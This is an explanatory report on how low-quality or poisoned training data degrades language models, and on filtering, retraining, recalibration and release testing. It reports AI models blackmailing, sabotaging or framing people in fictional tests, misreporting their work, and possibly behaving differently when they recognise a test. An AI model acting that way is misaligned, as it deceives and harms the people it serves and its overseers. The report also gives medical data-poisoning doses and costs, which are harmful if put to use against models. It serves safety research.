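Further fine-tuning can quickly remove emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of replies misaligned, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

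On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice evidently stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects but did not fully remove the original fault. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

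One likely reason for the quick recovery is that training on wrong advice mostly changes which of its existing personas a model adopts. The helpful assistant persona remains, and a few good examples make it the more likely one again. Reasoning through a science question, by contrast, is a skill, and if training has overwritten part of it, a model may have to relearn that part. This explanation fits the uneven repairs to Llama, but no experiment has tested it on both kinds of damage in the same model.

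Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that control misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did. Tweets are also documents rather than requests and answers, so they may cause damage through a different mechanism, which a remedy aimed at villainous characters might not address.

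Even for emergent misalignment, that remedy is unreliable. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt suppressed a misaligned persona inside models during fine-tuning. This cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model. But in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. The second result comes from one training run per condition, so it may not replicate.

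### Filtering tweets

Xing and colleagues suggest screening web text by social engagement before using it to update a model. Judging by their own figures, this would probably do little for an ordinary collection of tweets. Tweets with more than 500 interactions make up less than 3% of the text in their source, so a random sample contains few of them. Yet random tweets harmed Llama nearly as much as pure junk did on RULER and AdvBench. Removing the few high-engagement tweets is unlikely to prevent most of that harm.

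Filtering by length works better, but keeping only tweets of more than 100 tokens would discard 96% of the text. After training on these longer tweets, popular or not, Llama scored 75.2 on step-by-step ARC-Challenge, 90.1 on RULER and 61.2 on AdvBench, all within 4 points of the baseline.

A toxicity filter would miss most of the junk. Engagement-based junk had an average toxicity of 0.052 on an automatic classifier's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for its control tweets. Removing duplicates would not help either, since 14.1% of the control tweets were exact duplicates, compared with 5.1% of the junk.

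Quality classifiers look more promising for reasoning. After training on tweets that GPT-4o-mini had labelled high-quality, Llama scored within a point of its baseline on both step-by-step ARC-Challenge and RULER, while random tweets lowered its scores by 10 and 17 points. But the high-quality tweets raised AdvBench risk as much as random tweets did, which makes sense, because they give a model no more practice in refusing than random ones do.

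Llama scored 86.2 on RULER after training on pure content-based junk, 10 points higher than after training on random tweets. This is unexpected because a random sample should contain both content-based junk and high-quality tweets, so its effect should fall between theirs. Either chance had a large effect on the scores or the random sample differed in some other way, such as length, so the benefit of the classifier is also uncertain.

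Filters can also fail on the examples used for instruction tuning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini acquires at this stage, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. The traits apparently also spread through answers that look harmless, which a filter would miss.

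Developers may be able to catch some of what a filter misses by looking inside the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, well before the model gave any misaligned replies.

### Dilution, small steps and order

Mixing junk with better text protects some models more than others. In the current version of the tweet experiment, Llama's AdvBench risk was 68.0 with no engagement-based junk and 68.6 with 20%, but 89.0 with 50%. With 20% junk, Qwen2.5 0.5B's RULER score had already fallen from 67.8 to 62.4, and its AdvBench risk had risen from 71.2 to 80.2.

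Every mixture had the same total size, so those with a smaller share of junk also had fewer junk tokens, about 240,000 at 20%. The results therefore can't show whether the good text protected Llama or whether there was too little junk to do much harm. A mixture of one million junk tokens and four million good ones would also be 20% junk, but it might do more damage.

The tweet experiment showed that a smaller learning rate limits both the damage from junk and what the model learns. The slower learning is a drawback because an update is usually meant to teach a model something new. Combining a smaller rate with dilution protected Llama further. With 20% junk at a tenth of the usual rate, Llama ended less than 3 points below its baseline on RULER.

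Developers can also put the best text last, but they normally lower the learning rate as pre-training goes on, so that text arrives when each step changes the model least. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found that sorting text from worst to best clearly beat shuffling it when the rate stayed constant, but that the advantage shrank under the usual schedule. They then lowered the rate more gently and averaged the last few saved versions of the model. Together, these changes raised average benchmark scores by 1.64% over shuffling, in models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. This gain is modest and concerns general ability. The study did not measure calibration or ethics.

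Wang and colleagues advise developers to check data most carefully near the end of training. Continual pre-training on new web text happens even later, when there may be little training left to correct what the model learns from it.

### Harmful text that helps

Removing all harmful text can backfire. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 for the safest to 5 for the most harmful and pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had safety training, followed by fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests, with each row from the third onwards adding to the one above:

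| Pre-training text | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| + text scored 1–3, rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| + refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + tags that mark unsafe passages | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. But the 5-point rise in the second row is small, and the safest text also covers fewer subjects, which could have affected the model in other ways. The drop from 43.8% to about 8% is much stronger evidence that adding the right text works better than only deleting harmful text. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from needless refusals, but its results section reports none.

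After ordinary safety training, all the models seemed safe and complied with almost no harmful requests. A small amount of harmless arithmetic training then brought back the difference between them, so the maths training matters as much as the filtering. Similarly, a developer who retrained a model's refusals after updating it on tweets could see good test results that lasted only until the next update.

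In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text in pre-training and found that such text can make a model easier to correct. Models trained on more toxic text wrote more of it at first, but they also recognised it better and represented toxicity more separately from other ideas. That separation should make it easier to reduce toxicity without affecting anything else. Too much toxic text could reverse the benefit, and the best amount is unknown.

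Developers may not need to filter training data for alignment if they add enough good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text about the behaviour of AI systems to an existing training mix improved alignment, had only a marginal effect on general ability and complemented post-training. This doesn't justify keeping slogans, gossip or false claims, because a model has to recognise abuse to refuse to write it but gains nothing comparable from clickbait.

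### Teaching reasons

When a model is trained on examples of good behavior, their quality can matter more than their number. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested older Claude models in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

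A much smaller dataset worked better, although its examples did not resemble the test. In each example, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The first drafts had almost no effect, even though they were not low-quality by any ordinary standard.

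Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also cut blackmail, from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of constitution training lasted through later reward training. Unlabelled text of the same general form as web pages can therefore improve a model's conduct as well as harm it. However, Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour mainly to gaps in the original safety training. Poor text had not damaged these models, and repairing such damage may be harder than filling those gaps.

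Models that behaved better were not always consistent. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse if the AI had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A name should not change a moral judgment, so these are failures of ethical consistency that a low rate of blackmail would hide.

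Narrow repairs can hide problems in a similar way. The models trained on cases resembling the test did better on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice examples may therefore be an exception, and a developer could not assume that they would work on a junk-trained model.

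### Restoring calibration

Overconfidence would probably be the easiest kind of damage to repair, if junk training turns out to cause it. The standard method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for classifiers in 2017. It divides the model's score *z* for each possible answer by the same temperature, *T*, before converting the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

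Suppose a model's scores for four options are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The model gives the first option a probability of 81% when *T* = 1 and 55% when *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that produces the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers, and use that value for new questions.

Dividing the scores by a positive temperature doesn't change their order, so the highest-scoring option stays the same. If that option is wrong, raising the temperature lowers the model's confidence in it but doesn't correct the answer or restore facts the model has lost.

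Another method, histogram binning, replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that were right on the known questions. In the earlier example, a model answers 1,000 questions with 57% accuracy and a mean confidence of 80%. Of the 500 answers it gives with 95% confidence, 340 are right, so binning would lower their confidence to 68%. The 160 wrong answers would no longer have high confidence, but neither would the 340 right ones, so the user would have no high-confidence answers to rely on. The model would still make 430 mistakes, and its AUROC would still be 0.63, because binning keeps the answers in the same order.

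Recalibration also loses its effect with further training, as it did when Sumit and colleagues trained their calibrated Qwen model on its own answers. A developer would have to fit a new temperature after each update, using questions like those that users ask. A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about science and underconfident about geography. It also doesn't change a model's tone, which would take further training, like the training that taught Llama 3 8B to state its confidence more accurately.

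Most moral questions have no answer key to fit a temperature to. Using a higher temperature anyway could make a model less consistent. If a model makes the same choice 95% of the time when asked to help with a certain scam, whether that choice is to help or to refuse, doubling the temperature of the choice lowers the figure to 81%.

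## What this means for deployed models

The tweet experiment is weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026, because their developers filter the training text and train the models extensively afterwards. Organisations that fine-tune open models, or update them on fresh web or user text, have more reason to worry. Ordinary benchmarks can miss a rise in confident errors in either case, so developers need to measure those errors directly.

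### How far the results carry over

Most of the models that Xing and colleagues tested had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the most sensitive, Llama 3 8B, dates from 2024. The newest, a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B from mid-2025, was the least sensitive. Xing and colleagues think sensitivity varied because the original models and their pre-training differed. Current models might resist junk data even better, but one resistant model doesn't establish a trend. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also got worse after junk training, but that test had no control run.

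The share of junk is a bigger difference. In the experiment, junk made up 20% to 100% of a tweet-only update. Commercial training sets are much larger. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, the company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The experiment's 1.22 million junk tokens would be at most one in eight million of those. A web-scale corpus surely contains far more junk than the experiment did, but also far more good text.

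OpenAI adds that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is not a modification of an earlier model. Its main training was therefore not the kind of update that Xing and colleagues studied, although later versions might be produced by one.

Commercial chatbots also get far more post-training than the 5,000 short examples in the experiment. This can restore refusals and reasoning, but it can also increase overconfidence. Many chatbots can search the web too. In Bittel's article, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would look it up, answer correctly and be perfectly calibrated. Searching makes an answer depend less on the training text, but the model must still judge the pages it finds.

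### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's filters work. OpenAI's summary describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but doesn't include the criteria or how much text the filters removed. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), community sites, conversations with ChatGPT users whose settings allow it, and text written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Readers can't tell from the summary whether a short viral tweet would pass the filters.

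OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, has one sentence on filtering, and the only aim it mentions is removing personal information. Elsewhere the card attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pre-training data, but it doesn't explain what OpenAI changed.

Anthropic describes the training data of its June 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes researchers' complaint that the company stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Contamination can mean leaked test questions as well as harmful text, so this complaint may have little to do with low-quality data.

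Developers disclose more about errors than about calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often GPT-6 Astra repeated that error or made any error at all. It made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test does not compare errors with confidence, so GPT-6 Astra could still give its remaining wrong answers with as much confidence as before, or more.

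Two other tests measured how honestly models reported their own work. When a task required a search tool that wasn't available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. It also misreported its work on coding tasks four times as often. GPT-6 Astra is an improvement in both respects, but a model can report its actions honestly and still be overconfident about science.

Anthropic comes closer to addressing calibration, at least in how it defines honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty, which it defines as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. Declining to guess is useful, but it does not show that the model is well calibrated.

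New models can also get worse at some tasks. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models. It addressed this mainly by changing the system prompt, the instructions its app gives the model. Companies that use the model with their own instructions would presumably not benefit from that fix. Simula's page quotes the criticism that the card reports these regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable regressions. There is no evidence that poor data caused any of these regressions.

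### Who is most exposed

A company that updates an open model on last month's posts from a single platform comes much closer to the experiment's conditions, because it doesn't dilute the junk with a large amount of ordinary web text. Junk is also easy to find. Xing and colleagues cite a figure of about 500 million tweets a day. At that rate, users write 40,000 tweets in about seven seconds, which is roughly the number in the experiment's junk set.

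Fine-tuning on a company's own records carries a different risk, because old support chats may contain wrong answers that nobody corrected. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o began to misbehave broadly when a quarter of its health examples were subtly wrong. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the chats are accurate. A company that keeps only the chats its users rated highly also selects text by popularity, as Xing and colleagues did, although a good rating for a helpful answer is a better sign of quality than likes on a post.

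These developers can at least keep the old model. If they notice that an update has damaged the model, they can return to the previous version and try again with better text or a lower learning rate.

### Why damage can go unnoticed

A model can lose most of one ability while keeping a similar one. The junk-trained Llama could still find a single fact in a long text, but it scored 22.4 on variable tracking, against 86.3 after training on control tweets. Variable tracking requires following a chain of assignments to find every variable with a certain value. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 99.6 and 98.6 on two tests of finding a single fact, but 12.6 on a third, where its control model scored 97.4. A developer who ran only one or two of these tests could have missed the losses.

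False medical text can be even harder to detect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors. Yet these models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical language models.

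According to TechSpot's report on the study, more than 7% of the answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The figure is hard to interpret because the article omits the rate for a clean model. With larger doses, the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false text had not covered. Changes to the prompt and further instruction tuning did not repair the damage.

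Misinformation did harm at 0.001% of the corpus, while 20% junk tweets hardly affected Llama's reasoning. One reason is that the effect of a false claim about a drug depends mainly on how much other text there is about that drug, not on the size of the whole corpus. The study covered 60 medical topics, which together appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, or less than 0.1% per topic on average. Misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the corpus could therefore make up more than 1% of the text on a single topic. A good score on a general medical exam is weak evidence that a model is accurate on any one topic, and a model that picks the right option in an exam may still repeat a false claim when it writes freely.

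TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that an attack on this scale against a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 generated articles and cost less than $100. If the effect depends on the share of false text and the articles get past the filters, the same attack on a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 200,000 articles and cost less than $500. The models in the study were small, with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters. The experiment is not evidence that GPT-4 or Llama 2 has been damaged in this way, although NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the attack as if it had targeted them.

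Alber and colleagues measured false medical statements, not confidence or willingness to help with harmful requests, but their work shows that standard tests can miss the damage done by bad training data. As a safeguard, they propose a program that checks a model's medical claims against a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other terms. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about 80% of its alarms were correct, so a reviewer would have to dismiss about one in five.

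### How overconfidence defeats human review

Many organisations can't afford to check every answer, so they might have people review only the uncertain ones. Suppose that a company's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week, and that answers with more than 80% confidence go straight to users. Suppose also that reviewers correct every error they see. The company then updates the model on poor data, and the total number of wrong answers rises from 1,500 to 1,700. These invented figures show two possible outcomes:

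| | Before the update | After, overconfident | After, confidence falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that skip review | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| **Errors that reach users** | **300** | **420** | **250** |
| Answers that people review | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 1,200 | 1,280 | 1,450 |

If confidence falls along with accuracy, the extra mistakes go to the reviewers, and fewer errors reach users than before. The company has to do 1,000 more reviews a week, and the longer queue is a warning that something has changed.

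If the model stays as confident as before, 120 more errors reach users each week, or more than 6,000 a year. The review queue stays the same length, and the share of wrong answers in it rises only from 30% to 32%. The reviewers would hardly notice, because the rule sends them only low-confidence answers.

The company could raise the threshold to 90%, but it would need graded answers to know whether that was enough. It also has to keep the wording of its confidence question fixed. At the rates Meyer and colleagues found, switching to an equivalent wording could move 400 to 900 answers a week across the threshold, more than many data updates might.

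In the same study, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 short claims about the lives of 20 people and stated its confidence in each. Five claims contradicted Wikipedia, and the model's average confidence in those five was 83%. A false claim with that confidence would have skipped review, though five claims are far too few for a reliable estimate. Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide what to check first, not as a guarantee that an answer is true.

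Asking the chatbot afterwards how well it did may not help either. In the study Bittel describes, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14. The study used an older version of Gemini, and current models may estimate their own performance more accurately.

### How people respond to confident wording

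Users are the last people who can catch an error in an unreviewed answer, but they often trust an answer because it sounds sure. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. In the first of two steps, they gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in each answer. Human raters, or classifiers trained on their ratings, sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong.

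GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, with rates ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The larger Llama model was wrong in 39% of such answers and the smaller one in 49%. Both Llama models were about as accurate when they sounded sure as when they hedged, so readers could tell almost nothing from the wording about whether an answer was right.

In the second step, bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer. They could rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Multiplying this rate by the error rate estimates how often people would rely on a wrong answer:

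| Strongly worded answers from GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| People rely on the answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| People rely on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The Japanese result is a reason not to test only in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this may not make its users more careful, because people who took hedges seriously in English were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where such phrases are a normal part of polite speech.

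The estimates are limited because the error rates come from exam questions, the reliance rates come from geography trivia, and the participants risked nothing by trusting a wrong answer. The models also date from 2024 and used these phrases because they were prompted to. Chatbots usually state an answer plainly, which isn't very reassuring because Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

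Poor training data could therefore mislead more people without changing the chatbot's tone. In the company example, if users relied on 65% of the unreviewed errors, they would act on about 273 wrong answers per week after the update, compared with 195 before.

### A release test

Xing and colleagues call for routine "cognitive health checks" for models in use. A developer could turn this into a test with four parts, which it runs on both the old and the new model before each release:

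| Check | Test material | Reason to hold back the update |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Questions from real use, with known answers | The gap between confidence and accuracy grows |
| Confident errors | The same questions | More of the answers above the review threshold are wrong |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound alarming | The new model helps with more of the harmful requests |
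| Moral consistency | Reworded dilemmas, and paired cases of judging and acting | More verdicts change, or more actions contradict them |

The developer should set a separate limit for each part of the test before seeing the results, because in a combined score better refusals could hide worse calibration. The test includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass the compliance check. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should repeat that check after a little harmless fine-tuning, since refusals can look intact until then.

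To compare a new model with an older one, evaluators have to retest the older model alongside it. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Mistakes in the test can also affect scores, so a sudden drop is a reason to check the settings before attributing it to the training data. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

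A comparison with the old model is enough to decide whether to release the new one, but tracing a problem to the new data would still require a control model.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in confident errors from 5% to 7%, as in the example of the company. By the usual convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. The number of confident answers it needs from each model is approximately

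*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false results and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 0.05 and 0.07, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200.

If 60% of a model's answers are above the threshold, the developer needs about 3,700 questions to get 2,200 confident answers. A test with 200 questions would usually miss the rise. Detecting a larger rise, from 5% to 10%, takes only about 430 confident answers from each model.

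Testing the old and new models on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed to detect a difference in accuracy, because the models tend to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that, among questions both models answer confidently, the new model gets 3% wrong that the old one got right, and 1% right that the old one got wrong. About 780 such questions are enough to detect this difference of two percentage points. This comparison leaves out questions on which only the new model is confident. Those may include its worst mistakes, so the developer should check them separately.

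Grading probably takes the most work. Testing two models on 3,700 questions produces 7,400 answers, and at two minutes each, one person would need about six working weeks to grade them. Questions with fixed answers take much less work because software can grade them, but they may not resemble what users ask. Measuring ten subjects separately, each with the same precision, would take ten times as many questions.

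Running several checks also makes false alarms more likely. If each of four checks has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that the new model is worse, about one harmless update in ten will fail at least one check. Cutting that chance to a quarter for each check would fix this, but would raise the number of confident answers needed from each model to about 3,100. For a small company, a sensible compromise is to test thoroughly for confident errors in the one or two subjects where a mistake would do the most harm.

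### Rare failures

The main objection to such tests is that they miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers. A test with 2,200 answers has an 80% chance of containing no dangerous advice. If the model answers a million questions a day, about 100 of those answers will be dangerous. The developer would need about 30,000 test answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

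GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted targets in one test of unauthorised hacking, but OpenAI similarly cautions that this does not establish that the model would respect every limit in real use. OpenAI also lists as a limitation that models may behave differently if they recognise a test. False text about a single drug could also go undetected by any test that doesn't ask about that drug.

The objection is correct, but confident errors are not rare at these rates, and a test of practical size can detect a rise from 5% to 7%. Developers can look for rarer failures with questions designed to provoke them, and can keep checking after release. The company in the example could send a random 5% of its high-confidence answers to reviewers, adding 300 answers a week to a queue of 4,000. If it had audited the old model in the same way, it could detect a rise to 10% within two weeks and a rise to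 7% in seven or eight weeks.
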